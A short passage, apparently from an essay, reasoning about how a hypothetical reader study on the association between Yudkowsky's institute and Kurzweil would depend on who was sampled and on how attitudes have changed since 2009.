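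The result would also depend on who the readers were. A sample of the general public could show how the link affects ordinary newspaper readers, but Yudkowsky's institute most needed the respect of AI researchers and large donors, and it would be difficult to recruit more than a thousand of either. A test run today also couldn't show what happened in 2009. Readers today have probably used a chatbot, and many have heard famous scientists warn of extinction, so they may care much less about what Kurzweil thinks than someone who had heard the idea only at one of his talks.
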